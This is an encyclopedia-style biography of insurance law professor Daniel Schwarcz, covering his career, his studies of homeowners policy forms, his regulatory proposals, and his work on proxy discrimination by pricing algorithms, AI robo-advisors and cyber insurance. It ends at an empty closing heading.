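# Daniel Schwarcz: insurance law scholar at the University of Minnesota

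## Education, law practice and posts at Minnesota

Daniel Schwarcz is an American law professor who studies insurance contracts, pricing and regulation. He has taught at the University of Minnesota Law School since 2007 and holds its Fredrikson & Byron professorship. He also studies artificial intelligence and the law, according to *Professor Daniel Schwarcz*, a guest biography on the legal podcast site Legal Talk Network.

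People outside insurance law now read Schwarcz mainly for his work on AI. He worked on a randomized controlled trial, an experiment that assigns people to groups by chance, to measure how newer AI tools change lawyers' work. The University of Minnesota Law School noted in *Prof. Daniel Schwarcz Interviewed on “LawDroid” Podcast* (2026) that he discussed the trial on the legal technology podcast. Earlier that year, he drew on emerging evidence to argue in a trade article that lawyers who use AI are starting to outperform comparable lawyers who do not, and that this puts cautious firms at a growing disadvantage. The school described the article in *Prof. Daniel Schwarcz Authors Article Regarding Performance of AI-Assisted Lawyers* (2026). He also writes about cyberattack insurance for Lawfare, a site on law and national security.

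University of Minnesota Law School's *Faculty News & Honors* put Schwarcz seventh on a list of the most downloaded papers for 2023 on SSRN, an online archive where academics post papers, often before a journal prints them. Downloads are a rough measure of readership and reflect curiosity more than quality. 2023 was the first full year of ChatGPT, but his interest in AI began earlier. On the Risky Science Podcast, which covers risk modeling, he traced it back more than a decade, to the question of what would happen when insurers used machine learning to price policies and handle claims.

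### Education and early career

Schwarcz earned his bachelor's degree at Amherst College and his law degree at Harvard, both magna cum laude (American Law Institute, 2017). At Harvard he was an articles editor of the Harvard Law Review, a student-run journal in which law professors compete to publish. He was also a John M. Olin Fellow in Law and Economics, a field in which scholars evaluate legal rules by the incentives and costs they create. He later edited a book called *The Law and Economics of Insurance*.

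After law school he clerked for Judge Sandra Lynch of the United States Court of Appeals for the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England and Puerto Rico. Clerks research the law for a judge and help draft opinions, and the job is a common first step for graduates who want to teach. He then practiced at Ropes & Gray, a large firm with roots in Boston, mainly on insurance matters. Schwarcz, now best known for criticizing insurers' contracts, told the Risky Science Podcast that his clients were insurers, that most of the work was in property and casualty insurance (cover for homes, cars, businesses and legal liability), and that he did not practice "for a terribly long time".

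Schwarcz then returned to Harvard for two years as a Climenko Fellow and Lecturer on Law. Climenko Fellows teach for a fixed term and write articles that will help them get hired as law professors. Their teaching is practical. Daniel Eric Rauch, who took up the same post in 2022, lists his course as first-year legal research and writing. Schwarcz's fellowship probably began around 2005, since he joined the Minnesota faculty in 2007.

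### The field he chose

Schwarcz explained his choice of subject in a speech to the American Law Institute, printed in its *2017 Proceedings*. He argued that insurance mattered a great deal to practicing lawyers but that law schools paid it little attention. Insurers pay a substantial share of what defense lawyers earn and injured plaintiffs recover, so they fund much of American civil litigation. Yet many law schools rarely offered a course in insurance law, and very few professors specialized in it.

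In the United States, the states are the main regulators of insurance. Schwarcz put the number of state insurance departments at more than 50, including those of the District of Columbia and the territories, and their combined staff at more than 11,000. Each department enforces its own state's statutes, so an insurer that sells nationally answers to dozens of regulators. The departments coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), where their heads meet, share data and draft model rules. A model rule is binding only in states that adopt it, and states often change the rule or choose not to adopt it.

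The main jobs of state regulators are to check that insurers hold enough money to pay claims when they fall due (solvency regulation), review prices in many lines of insurance, and oversee insurance contracts.

In the same speech, Schwarcz recounted the history of the price reviews to set up his argument that the reasons for the rules no longer hold. Through the 19th century and much of the 20th, competing property and casualty insurers wrote their contracts and fixed their prices together. Lawmakers first attacked this as a breach of antitrust law but later came to accept it. They reasoned that a single insurer has too few past losses to predict future ones well, and that competing on price would tempt it to charge too little. It would keep the profit in a good year, but in a catastrophic year it would fail and leave some of its policyholders unpaid. The best-known case was the San Francisco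 earthquake of 1906. Pooled data and common contracts improved the predictions, so by the middle of the 20th century the states allowed insurers to cooperate. In exchange, the states reviewed the resulting prices, much as they reviewed electricity prices, to stop insurers from charging excessive or unfairly discriminatory rates.

Insurers stopped setting prices jointly several decades ago, but much of the review system remains. Schwarcz argues more generally that much state insurance regulation rests on assumptions that are outdated or were never right. He admitted to his audience that this view made him "not always the most popular person at gatherings of state insurance regulators".

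The contracts matter most for his early work. An insurer sells each kind of cover on a policy form, a standard text that it or an industry body drafted in advance. Ordinary buyers of home or car insurance do not negotiate the wording and seldom see it in time to compare policies. According to Schwarcz, insurers generally provided the full contract only after the sale and did not post it online. Regulators had long assumed that all companies used roughly the same text, in which case this would do little harm.

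A limit on state power also comes up again in his work on AI. Many large employers run self-insured health plans, in which the employer pays its workers' medical claims itself and often hires an insurance company only to process them. Only the federal government can regulate these plans. Schwarcz made this point when USA Today asked him about state laws that limit the use of AI to decide health claims, the law school reported in *Prof. Daniel Schwarcz Quoted by USA Today About Use of AI* (2026). Even a strict state law may not help a worker in a self-insured plan. At least nine states had passed or were considering such laws, and he thought their effect was unclear.

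### Posts and chairs

The title page of Schwarcz's September 2011 Senate statement, *Testimony of Daniel Schwarcz* (2011), lists him only as an associate professor at Minnesota. His May 2014 House statement, *Testimony of Daniel Schwarcz* (2014), adds the title of Solly Robins Distinguished Research Fellow. He later received the Fredrikson & Byron professorship. By spring 2024 he held his newest title, Distinguished University Teaching Professor, which apparently goes with a university-wide teaching award from the same academic year.

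A title like "Fredrikson & Byron Professor" is usually an honor with money attached, not a separate job. Fredrikson & Byron is a Minneapolis law firm. Typically, a donor gives a school money to invest and chooses the post's name, and the investment income covers some or all of the cost of a professor. In Schwarcz's field, for example, the insurer Liberty Mutual gave Boston College Law School $3 million to endow a chair in property and casualty insurance law, according to Insurance Journal's *BC Law Gets $3.1M from Liberty Mutual for P/C Insurance Professorship* (2008).

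Schwarcz's chair is best read as Minnesota's judgment of his standing. Some chairs pay for the teaching of one subject, but others reward professors already on the staff, who can trade one chair for another. For example, Oren Gross, an international lawyer at Minnesota, held one named professorship for two decades before the school moved him to a more prominent one, according to *Prof. Oren Gross Appointed Everett Fraser Professor of Law* (2026).

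### Prizes, teaching and the casebook

In 2017 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors best known for its summaries of American law, gave Schwarcz its Early Career Scholars Medal, which it awards every other year to one or two people. The selection that year began with letters to nearly all the country's law deans, and 88 replied. Each dean could nominate one full-time academic with three to ten years' experience. Nominees sent up to three pieces of writing, and a committee led by Justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the California Supreme Court judged them on scholarly merit and practical effect.

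Schwarcz met the second test through his work at the NAIC, where he was a consumer representative from 2007 to 2014. The Institute credited his research and advocacy there with changing how regulators worked. He shared the medal with Colleen Chien, a patent scholar at Santa Clara University. Two of his Minnesota colleagues have also won it, Amy Monahan before him and Francis Shen after. When Shen won, the law school reported in *Faculty News, Awards, and Grants* that its faculty had more medal winners than any other in the country.

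Liberty Mutual, a large insurer, funded an earlier prize. Its gift to Boston College included $100,000 for an annual cash award to the best law review article on property and casualty insurance. In 2011 the prize went to Schwarcz's *Reevaluating Standardized Insurance Policies* (2011), one of the sharper criticisms of what insurers sell. The article is about how far insurers' home policies depart from the supposed standard, mostly to the customer's disadvantage.

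By the law school's count in 2024, Schwarcz had won its teacher of the year prize, the Stanley V. Kinyon award, three times. The Murphy Institute's *Workshop on Regulation and Coordination*, an older notice for a talk at Tulane University, lists two of these awards, for 2007–08, his first year at Minnesota, and 2011–12. The university also gave him its 2023–24 Award for Outstanding Contributions to Graduate and Professional Education. Its entry for that award, University of Minnesota's *Daniel Schwarcz*, highlights his effort, at Minnesota and nationally, to get law professors to give first-year students individual comments on their writing. Grades in first-year law courses have traditionally depended on one final exam, so many students learn little about why they got the grade they did. His courses include torts, contracts, insurance law, health care regulation, commercial law, judicial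 opinion writing, and law and artificial intelligence.

Many American law students who take an insurance course use a casebook by Schwarcz and Kenneth Abraham of the University of Virginia. A casebook, the usual text for an American law course, collects edited court decisions with notes and questions. Abraham created this one, and Schwarcz joined him as co-author in the first half of the 2010s. In his medal speech, Schwarcz gave Abraham particular thanks for his advice and encouragement. The current edition, *Abraham and Schwarcz's Insurance Law and Regulation, Cases and Materials, 8th*, came out in June 2025. It covers the formation of insurance contracts, property, health, life, liability and car insurance, and reinsurance, which is the insurance that insurers buy for themselves. It includes four complete policy forms for students to work through, and now also covers the COVID-19 pandemic,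 the opioid lawsuits and generative AI.

The publisher describes the book as the principal text at more than a hundred law schools, which is slightly at odds with Schwarcz's remark that many schools rarely teach the subject. The Tulane notice, from about the time he joined the book, already gave the same figure, but for schools that *had* used the text. The figure is probably the number of schools that have ever used the book, and does not show that a hundred teach from it each year.

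Schwarcz also works regularly as an expert witness in insurance disputes, on what he calls a pretty broad range of issues. In American litigation, each side normally hires and pays its own experts. During his years in practice he was a lawyer for insurers, and he has also been a spokesman for policyholders.

### Co-authors

Schwarcz has written much of his work with co-authors, who differ by subject. He has worked with Abraham on insurance law as a whole. He wrote with Monahan, a specialist in employee benefits and health insurance, on how insurers define medically necessary care, and with Anya Prince on proxy discrimination by algorithms; the Iowa Law Review published both articles. He and Steven Schwarcz wrote about insurers as a threat to the wider financial system. He also wrote an article with Tom Baker and Kyle Logue on automated advice to insurance buyers, which he announced in September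 2025 (Schwarcz, 2025). His co-authors on studies of AI in legal work include two colleagues, Jonathan Choi and David Cleveland. According to the law school's spring 2023 *Faculty News & Honors*, Choi works on tax, statutory interpretation and the computational analysis of law, and Cleveland specializes in legal writing.

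## Insurance contracts, consumer protection and work with regulators

Schwarcz's prize-winning 2011 article, *Reevaluating Standardized Insurance Policies*, tested the old assumption that homeowners policies are much alike. He had repeated the claim himself in an earlier article. The last systematic comparison he could find dated from 1937.

The belief that insurers all used the same policy text had good historical grounds. In 1873 Massachusetts imposed a standard fire policy because insurers were quietly cutting cover to save money, and other states followed. Later, insurers that pooled their loss data needed a common contract so that they all counted losses the same way. An industry body, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), now drafts the common forms, and its HO3 form is the usual one for a detached house. But large insurers have plenty of loss data of their own, and electronic filing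 has made it easier for a company to clear its own wording with regulators. Schwarcz therefore had reason to doubt that insurers all still used the same text.

### Comparing the contracts

The contracts were hard to obtain because insurers did not release them before a sale, and even regulators often had incomplete copies or did not know which version a company was using. Schwarcz used his standing as an NAIC consumer representative to persuade state regulators to request the forms for him. He based the study on six states: California, Illinois, Nevada, North Dakota, Pennsylvania and South Dakota. Most of the states he contacted refused or never answered.

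He sought policies from the ten largest insurance groups in each state and ended up with policies from 24 groups, including the country's 13 largest, which together held more than two-thirds of the market. He then compared selected clauses in the policies with the 1999 HO3 form, choosing ones that often end up in court, matter a lot to customers or seemed to vary. Most of these clauses differed widely, and most departures from the form reduced coverage. Because he did not pick the clauses at random, his results can't be used to estimate what share of a typical policy differs from the form.

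A second comparison partly fixes this. For 16 groups in North Dakota and Pennsylvania, Schwarcz scored about 200 terms per policy. A term got +1 if it was clearly more generous than the HO3 version, −1 if clearly less generous and 0 otherwise, and he added up the scores. Because this count gives a trivial cut the same weight as a drastic one, he also graded the size of each departure from −3 to +3 and the importance of each term from 1 to 10, and multiplied the two. A moderate cut (−2) to a term of importance 8 then takes 16 points off a policy's score, compared with 1 under the simple count.

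Both methods gave similar results. Five of the 16 groups, all national companies, sold policies substantially worse than the standard. Three sold better ones, and most of the rest were close to it. Schwarcz did the scoring himself and an assistant spot-checked it, so the weights are one expert's judgment.

### The same loss under two policies

Suppose a family comes home from a week away and finds a laptop missing from the desk where they left it. The doors are locked and nothing is broken. The HO3 form covers property that goes missing from a known place if it was probably stolen, so the family has a good claim. Five companies in one insurance group used a form that excluded "mysterious disappearance" and theft by swindle or trick. Under that form, the insurer can refuse to pay because nobody can show how the laptop vanished. Schwarcz compared the exclusion to an older clause in business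 policies that required visible marks of a break-in, which several courts had refused to enforce.

Small changes in wording can also change how much a policy pays. Some insurers capped coverage for power surge damage at about $1,000 per item, while one group applied a $1,000 cap to everything the surge destroyed. If a surge ruins three appliances worth $900 each, a policy with the per-item cap pays $2,700 before any deductible, while one with the total cap pays $1,000. Schwarcz saw no good insurance reason for the total cap, since a per-item cap already encourages people to buy surge protectors.

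Policy wording does not show how insurers actually pay claims. An adjuster may pay for the laptop anyway. Courts read some harsh clauses narrowly, and in some states a statute overrides them. Schwarcz could not check how claims were paid because insurers had fought to keep company-level claims data private. He argued that the wording still matters because it limits what an insurer may refuse, and without that limit a customer depends on the company's goodwill when making a claim. That is a good reason to care about the wording, but we still do not know how many families in the laptop case go unpaid.

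Schwarcz did not measure premiums either, so the thinner policies may have been cheaper, and some customers may have preferred them. He leaned toward the explanation that some companies were exploiting customers' ignorance. His best argument is that exclusions can reduce moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when an insurer will bear the loss, only if customers know about them. Insurers often defend exclusions on this ground, but these companies kept theirs hidden. He also found that several of the insurers with the worst forms left longtime customers on older, more generous ones. One agent told him that the company had forbidden agents to switch those customers, for fear of "legal problems".

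Some of his other evidence is weaker. The worst forms came mostly from companies whose agents sell only that company's policies and so have little reason to point out a rival's better terms. But large insurers are more likely to use such agents and more able to write their own forms, which could explain the pattern without any exploitation. Schwarcz concluded that his data raised suspicion of exploitation but did not prove it.

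### The dispute with Robert Hartwig

Schwarcz presented early results to the NAIC in Seattle in August 2010. Robert Hartwig, president of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry-supported communications group, responded in October in PropertyCasualty360's *Greater Choice Key to Homeowners Market* (2010). He denied that homeowners policies covered less than they had five or ten years before. He wrote that every policy protected against fire, windstorm and theft, that hundreds of insurers offered thousands of other options to suit different needs and budgets, and that independent agents explained the differences. He also defended regulators, saying they checked that policies were readable and kept insurer failures rare. He conceded that the average customer may struggle with the contract beyond its summary page.

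Schwarcz replied two weeks later in *Policy Transparency, Coverage Floors Needed for Homeowners* (PropertyCasualty360, 2010). He had claimed that almost all, but not all, departures from the ISO forms were worse for customers. He argued that choice is worth little if nobody can see the options, and many agents he had interviewed believed that all the forms were essentially the same. He asked regulators to consider making insurers publish their forms, improving the information customers get before they buy, and making policies easier to read. He agreed with Hartwig that a single compulsory policy would be a mistake, but wanted lawmakers to consider a minimum level of coverage.

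Schwarcz had the stronger argument on the main point. Even if every policy covers theft, as Hartwig said, the family with the missing laptop may still not be paid. The low rate of insurer failures does not support Hartwig's case either, since covering less would, if anything, make a company less likely to fail. Hartwig's argument was stronger on change over time, because the study compared current policies with a 1999 standard and did not systematically trace each company's own policies from year to year. But some insurers kept older, more generous forms for existing customers, which does suggest that those companies had reduced coverage.

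### What regulators did

That same month, the NAIC's property and casualty committee voted to set up a working group on whether customers could compare policies, PropertyCasualty360 (2010) reported. The group later wrote guides to good practice for posting policies online and building price-comparison websites, according to the NAIC's *Transparency and Readability of Consumer Information*. Opponents told the group that differing state rules and optional amendments make policies hard to compare.

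The working group still exists, and its NAIC tasks for 2026 include helping consumers see differences between policy forms. In July 2025 it was revising its shopping guide for homeowners. Brenda Cude, a consumer representative, welcomed the work in *Update of NAIC’s Homeowners Shopping Tool* (2025) and advised the group to use far fewer words.

The states did less, so Schwarcz changed the NAIC's agenda far more than he changed what homeowners could find out before buying. Nevada soon posted the forms of its ten largest homeowners insurers, but Schwarcz found between ten and fifty documents per company, most of them discontinued or optional, and a shopper could hardly tell which ones applied. A decade later, the consumer group United Policyholders named Maine, Missouri, Nevada, Oklahoma and Texas as states with forms online in *Essential Protections When Buying Insurance* (2021). Researchers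 at Rutgers also counted only five such states, according to United Policyholders' *Rutgers Law School’s Essential Protections for Policyholders Report Recommends Improvements by States*.

Schwarcz was acting as what he and Brett McDonnell, a Minnesota colleague, called a "regulatory contrarian", a person or office attached to a regulator but independent of it, with the job of challenging its assumptions. Schwarcz cited the working group as evidence that such people can get a regulator to act when it otherwise would not.

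### Pressure from Washington

In September 2011, Schwarcz testified to the Senate that state regulators had generally failed to make insurance markets understandable, and that the NAIC had refused to publish data on how companies treated customers or on where people could find affordable property insurance (Schwarcz, 2011). He wanted the federal government to press the states to do better. He said earlier federal pressure had led them to strengthen solvency rules, coordinate the licensing of agents and speed up the review of new products.

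Credit Slips' *Daniel Schwarcz on the Lack of Transparency in Insurance Consumer Protection* (2012) summarized the puzzle behind his longer article on the subject: most financial regulators rely heavily on disclosure and seldom dictate products or prices, but state insurance regulators either control a practice directly or leave it alone. By the time the article was published as *Transparently Opaque*, Schwarcz (2014) wanted more than pressure and proposed extending the powers of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, to insurance.

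Schwarcz also thought the federal government had an interest in keeping insurers stable. With Steven Schwarcz, a Duke law professor, he wrote *Regulating Systemic Risk in Insurance* (2014), a response to the near-collapse of the insurer AIG in 2008. After the crisis, Congress allowed federal officials to place individual firms under Federal Reserve supervision if their failure could endanger the financial system. They argued that this approach overlooked the danger of many insurers failing or pulling back at the same time. Insurers often hold similar investments and follow similar rules. If a shock makes them all sell the same bonds at once, prices fall and other holders lose money, even if none of the sellers is especially large.

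The usual reply is that insurers are much safer than banks because most customers cannot demand their money back overnight. This argument is strong for ordinary home or car insurance but weaker for life insurers, which hold large bond portfolios and sell some policies that customers can cash in.

Schwarcz (2015) argued that state regulators focused on each insurance company separately and so failed to see risk building up across companies with the same owner. One example is shadow insurance, in which an insurer passes risk to a reinsurer that its own corporate group owns. The insurer looks safer, but the group may still carry the risk. On the Risky Science Podcast, Schwarcz called for stricter rules on when insurers get credit for these deals, with collateral from a truly independent institution.

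### Employers, sick workers and necessary care

Schwarcz's main work on health insurance is with Amy Monahan. Their *Will Employers Undermine Health Care Reform by Dumping Sick Employees?* (2011) examines a side effect of the 2010 Affordable Care Act (ACA), which gave employers a reason to encourage sick workers to buy their own insurance. Before the ACA, seriously ill workers had good reason to stay on an employer's plan, because insurers selling to individuals could reject them or exclude their illness. The ACA required those insurers to accept everyone and barred them from charging sick people more, which made individual coverage a realistic alternative for these workers.

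An employer could offer a plan with low premiums and good benefits for healthy people, but few specialists and poor cover for long-term drugs. Healthy workers would stay, and some sick workers would leave by choice for the individual market. The employer would save money, but premiums in that market would rise as sicker people joined. Workers with an adequate and affordable offer from an employer generally could not get the new federal subsidies, which would discourage them from leaving. The article came out about three years before the main rules took effect, so its argument rests on employers' incentives, not on evidence of what they did.

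Employers with self-insured plans have a stronger incentive to discourage expensive patients from staying, because they pay the claims themselves and keep the savings when those patients leave. A 1974 federal law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), bars states from treating these plans as insurers, so the plans do not have to cover the benefits that states require. They are also exempt from the ACA's list of essential benefits, which leaves employers more room to design a plan that sick people will dislike.

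ERISA also lets employers write plans that reserve discretion over claims, and a court will then usually overturn a refusal to pay only if it was arbitrary. Many of these disputes are about "medical necessity", since health plans generally pay only for care that meets that test. In *Rules of Medical Necessity*, Monahan and Schwarcz examined how insurers have turned a broad standard that leaves much to professional judgment into detailed written rules. A rule might, for example, require a set number of weeks of physical therapy before back surgery. Doctors and patients can look up such a rule, and it treats similar patients alike. But it can be wrong for an unusual patient, and insurers, which save money when rules are strict, often write or choose the rules themselves.

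### An exchange for homeowners insurance

Schwarcz returned to homeowners insurance as climate change made it more expensive. Graves's *Fixing America's Broken Insurance Markets in a Time of Climate Change* reports that Florida premiums had risen by 40 to 100 percent in a few years and that insurers in 25 states had raised rates by double digits in a single year. Schwarcz's *Obamacare for Homeowners Insurance* (2024) details his proposed solution, a federal framework modeled on the Affordable Care Act. States could adapt parts of the framework and apply for waivers.

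The framework would first require every homeowners policy to be at least as generous as the HO3 form and to cover flood damage, which most homeowners wrongly think is already covered. Insurers avoid covering floods because a flood strikes many houses in one place at once, so selling more policies there does not spread the risk. The National Flood Insurance Program, which now provides most flood cover itself, would instead reinsure private companies against catastrophic floods.

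Insurers would have to accept every applicant. They could base prices only on a short list of factors, such as the house's location and construction, past claims, and proven precautions like a hail-resistant roof. Within those limits they could charge what they liked, and states would lose their power to block "excessive" rates.

Competition would have to hold prices down, which Schwarcz saw as a problem. In one survey he cited, only 30 percent of homeowners had switched insurers in the previous three years. Agents can collect 5 to 15 percent of the premium each year even when a policy just renews. On a public exchange, homeowners would enter their details once and see competing offers for comparable cover. People with low incomes would get subsidies.

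The comparison with Obamacare helps explain how the plan would work but is misleading about who would pay. The ACA stops insurers from charging people more because they are ill, so the healthy help pay for the sick. Schwarcz instead wants insurers to charge people more for living in dangerous places, so that they build elsewhere or protect their homes. In *An ‘Obamacare’ for homeowners insurance could protect against climate change*, published in The Hill, he acknowledged that premiums would rise for people in those places who earn too much for a subsidy. He also expected insurance agents to fight the exchange, and did not claim that Congress would pass such a plan soon.

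He has since worked on a smaller reform, group property insurance that a town arranges and its residents choose to join, much as workers join an employer's health plan. The insurer and the town would both gain from local work such as clearing brush or improving drainage. Most states have laws that make such policies unworkable, and Schwarcz (2026) argues for changing them so that insurers can experiment.

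### Has he changed his mind about disclosure?

Asked about opaque AI models on the Risky Science Podcast, Schwarcz said that disclosure in general is cheap, usually accomplishes little, and more often forestalls serious regulation than protects consumers. Most people, he said, do not read or understand disclosures. This view seems at odds with the years he spent demanding that insurers reveal their contracts.

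This is less of a reversal than it sounds. In 2011 Schwarcz already cited evidence that broad disclosure requirements usually fail, and suggested a minimum level of cover in case better information did not work. *Transparently Opaque* also defines transparency to include information for journalists, academics and consumer groups as well as shoppers, because they can read a policy form on everyone else's behalf. A customer who ignores the fine print can still benefit if a consumer magazine's coverage of it embarrasses the company.

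But his emphasis has moved from informing buyers to requiring a minimum level of cover, and he now seems to expect less of the individual reader. In 2010 he asked for better information for buyers before the sale, and in 2011 he wanted agents to provide it early. A minimum level of cover was then the fallback. In *The Role of Courts in the Evolution of Standard Form Contracts*, Schwarcz (2021) urged states to strongly consider requiring cover at least as generous as the HO3 form, and by 2024 the minimum was at the center of his plan.

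Schwarcz still expects a lot of individual shoppers. The minimum coverage would protect people who compare only price, so using the exchange would take less care than comparing policy forms. But the plan also removes the states' power to reject high rates, so if homeowners keep renewing without shopping around, little will hold prices down.

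## Arguments about algorithms, cyber insurance and liability for AI

Schwarcz compared the homeowners policies that insurers sell. In his writing on AI, he first looks at how insurers decide what to charge each person, and later at whether they could make AI companies behave more safely.

### Proxy discrimination

Lawyers long used "proxy discrimination" to mean deliberately discriminating through a neutral-looking substitute. After the law barred banks and insurers from considering race, for example, many of them refused to serve mostly Black neighborhoods instead. In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) argued that a company can now discriminate by proxy without meaning to. They defined proxy discrimination as a practice that looks neutral but falls more heavily on a legally protected group, and is useful to the company at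 least partly for that reason.

An insurer trains a pricing model on data about past customers and their claims. Training keeps whatever patterns predict claims, and nobody has to explain why they do. Suppose the law bars the insurer from using a trait that predicts claims, and nothing else in the data measures the same risk more directly. Removing the trait makes the predictions worse, so training gives weight to any permitted data that correlates with it and improves them again. If a regulator also bans the obvious substitutes, such as family medical history, training gives more weight to less obvious ones, such as shopping habits or location records.

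Their main example is a life insurer whose model sets higher premiums for members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns to improve African Americans' access to tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. State laws differ on whether life insurers may use genetic information, and the example concerns a state that forbids it.

In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 applicants carry a variant and cost the insurer an average of $1,200 a year, while the other 950 cost $200. The Facebook group includes 100 of the applicants, 32 of them carriers. Without test results, the model charges each group its average cost, which is $520 for members and $220 for non-members. A member without the variant then pays $300 more than a non-member who has it.

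If the insurer adds the test results to the data, membership no longer predicts claims, because carriers cost $1,200 whether or not they belong to the group. Prince and Schwarcz use this check to identify proxies. By the same check, the model is probably not using membership as a proxy for race, even if most of the people paying extra are Black, because membership would predict claims just as well in a model that controlled for race.

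That conclusion assumes that factors such as income and access to health care explain any racial gap in life expectancy. Schwarcz himself seems to doubt this. On the Risky Science Podcast, he said that race still predicts longevity in most contexts after controlling for other factors, and that a life insurer's model can proxy for race in "a million different ways" without anyone noticing. He worries much less about models that estimate a particular house's wildfire or storm risk, and he wants prices to reflect that risk.

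More data can also reduce the problem. Sex predicts car insurance claims partly because young women tend to drive more carefully than young men. Once sensors in the car record sudden stops, a driver's sex and proxies for it add less to a model's predictions. Huntington's disease is different because the gene itself causes the illness, so better data will only make a model more accurate at identifying who has the gene.

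The basic logic is sound, but Prince and Schwarcz argued mostly from hypothetical cases and did not measure how often real models do this. They admitted that it is immensely difficult to tell in practice whether a model does. Suspicions can also be wrong. In 2017, Schwarcz and two other co-authors found that credit scores did not stand in for income in one insurer's car insurance pricing, although critics have often said that they do in such pricing.

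### Five remedies

Existing law does little about accidental proxies. Employment and housing law can hold a company liable for unequal effects it did not intend, but state insurance law generally cannot. Even where such liability exists, the company can defend a practice as a business necessity, and a proxy that accurately predicts costs will usually qualify.

Prince and Schwarcz offered five possible remedies. The most drastic is to ban every pricing factor that the law does not specifically allow. The Affordable Care Act does this for health insurance, where premiums may vary only with family size, location, age and smoking. Such a ban blocks most proxies by making AI almost useless for pricing. But insurers can still pursue healthy customers through advertising or benefit design. Few people would also want a bank to lend on such limited information.

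Another option is to give models more data so that they measure risks directly. This helps with traits like careful driving, but it can worsen the problem for genetic disease and reduces people's privacy. The law could also require companies to disclose how their models affect protected groups, as mortgage lenders already do for race, sex and income. These figures can show unequal results but not whether a proxy caused them.

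The most precise remedy is a statistical method that the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor published in 2011. In the BRCA example, the insurer would first train the model with the test results included, so that group membership gets no weight. It would then set prices as if every applicant had the average 5 percent chance of carrying a variant. Everyone would pay $250, and the insurer would collect the same total as before. However, the insurer must gather information it is barred from using, and may learn how much it could gain by discriminating on purpose. Prince and Schwarcz also expected constitutional challenges and doubted that regulators had the skill to check the calculations.

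Their last suggestion is to make companies give a plausible causal explanation for the variables that matter most in a model, since some models use 70,000 variables and nobody could review them all. New York's insurance regulator had recently introduced a similar rule for life insurers that use outside data. An insurer could explain why stained teeth in a photograph predict an early death, since they suggest smoking, but would struggle to explain why a hairstyle does.

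### Health claims and automated sales advice

Insurers can also use AI to help decide whether to pay claims. According to the University of Minnesota Law School, Schwarcz told USA Today in 2026 that state limits on this practice cannot apply to self-insured health plans. He also said that most of the bills he had seen required a human to sign off on the computer's proposal but did not define what signing off involved. He expected reviewers to get a little lazy over time and approve whatever the computer suggested.

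On the podcast, he described a more promising safeguard used by some insurers, who let AI approve claims but not deny them. A regulator could check compliance with that rule far more easily than it could check how carefully a doctor read each file. But the rule would not help a patient whose claim goes to an overworked human reviewer, and Schwarcz noted that lawsuits already raise the question of whether doctors who handle hundreds or thousands of claims are meeting their legal duties.

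Schwarcz wants stricter rules for AI that sells. A robo-advisor is a program that gives automated financial advice, and older ones mostly apply simple rules to a customer's answers. Schwarcz, Baker and Logue (2025), in *Regulating Robo-Advisors in an Age of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, argued that a chatbot able to hold a long, personal conversation could persuade large numbers of people to buy expensive and unsuitable products. (Kyle Logue joined after Schwarcz and Baker (2024), in *Regulating Robo-advisors in an Age of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, released a working version.)

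They proposed two layers of regulation. Robo-advisors that use generative AI to match people with financial products would need a license. All robo-advisors, including older ones, would also owe customers duties of care and loyalty, which courts or regulators could enforce after something went wrong. Licensing is meant to stop bad systems before they reach many people, and the duties give operators a reason to keep their systems working in customers' interests afterward.

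On the podcast, Schwarcz argued that generative AI is very good at personal persuasion, and that an insurance seller could use it to steer people toward whatever pays the highest commission. He saw the most danger in products like life insurance, where some policies are a bad fit for the buyer. He also thinks most ordinary people would gain little from generative AI, because they can already work out what insurance they need from simple rules. This is gloomier than the article, which says that AI could make expert advice widely available. If the article is right, the case for licensing is weaker, because delays and legal costs would keep useful advice from people who cannot afford a human adviser.

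### Can insurers act as regulators?

Many scholars hope that insurance can make dangerous activities safer. Omri Ben-Shahar and Logue, Schwarcz's co-author on robo-advisors, made a well-known case for this in 2012, and the Cato Institute published a condensed version. They argued that government regulators usually have no information advantage and are not paid for performance. An insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk, so it has good reason to study its customers and demand precautions.

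In 2022 Schwarcz and Kenneth Abraham disputed this, arguing that insurers' safety measures mostly just limit the damage from the moral hazard that insurance creates. Suppose a group of uninsured companies would have 10 accidents a year. With insurance they grow careless and would have 14, but the insurer's inspections reduce the number to 11. The insurer can truthfully say that its inspections prevented three accidents, but there is still one more than there would have been without insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz accepted that insurers sometimes reduce accidents below the uninsured level, but thought this much less common than enthusiasts claimed.

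Cyber insurance was a good place to test the idea, because insurers had sold it for years with little government regulation doing the same job. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) drew on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, insurers, regulators and the forensic investigators who work out how an attack happened. Kanowit (2022) reported 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022. *Lessons Lost* (2023), a companion paper by the same researchers and Rainer Böhme, also reports 69 interviews, apparently the same ones, and adds data on business relationships and an online workshop to check the findings.

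They found that lawyers often run the response to a cyberattack, even though few of them understand the technology. Companies put lawyers in charge because, if a lawyer hires the investigators, the company may be able to keep their findings from customers who sue. In an American lawsuit, each side can usually demand the other's relevant documents, but confidential communications made to get legal advice and material prepared for a lawsuit are exempt.

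This does not always work. After hackers stole the data of 100 million Capital One customers in 2019, the bank and its law firm hired the security company Mandiant, which wrote a report on what had failed and how to fix it. In 2020 a court ordered the bank to hand over the report. The court found that Capital One would have wanted much the same report for business reasons, and noted that some of the bank's technical staff and managers had received it.

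Lawyers responded by becoming more secretive. According to Schwarcz and colleagues, lawyers often tell investigators not to recommend improvements, limit who at the company can see the findings, and refuse to share anything written with insurers or the police. Increasingly, they tell investigators not to write a final report. The company may then fail to learn from the attack, and its insurer cannot find out which defenses work.

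Interviews are a good way to discover such habits, but they cannot show how many later attacks the secrecy caused. The researchers also found little sign that the secrecy affected what companies did before an attack. They proposed protecting the investigation itself from use in lawsuits, whether or not a lawyer runs it, and in return requiring companies to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis.

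### From cyberattacks to AI safety

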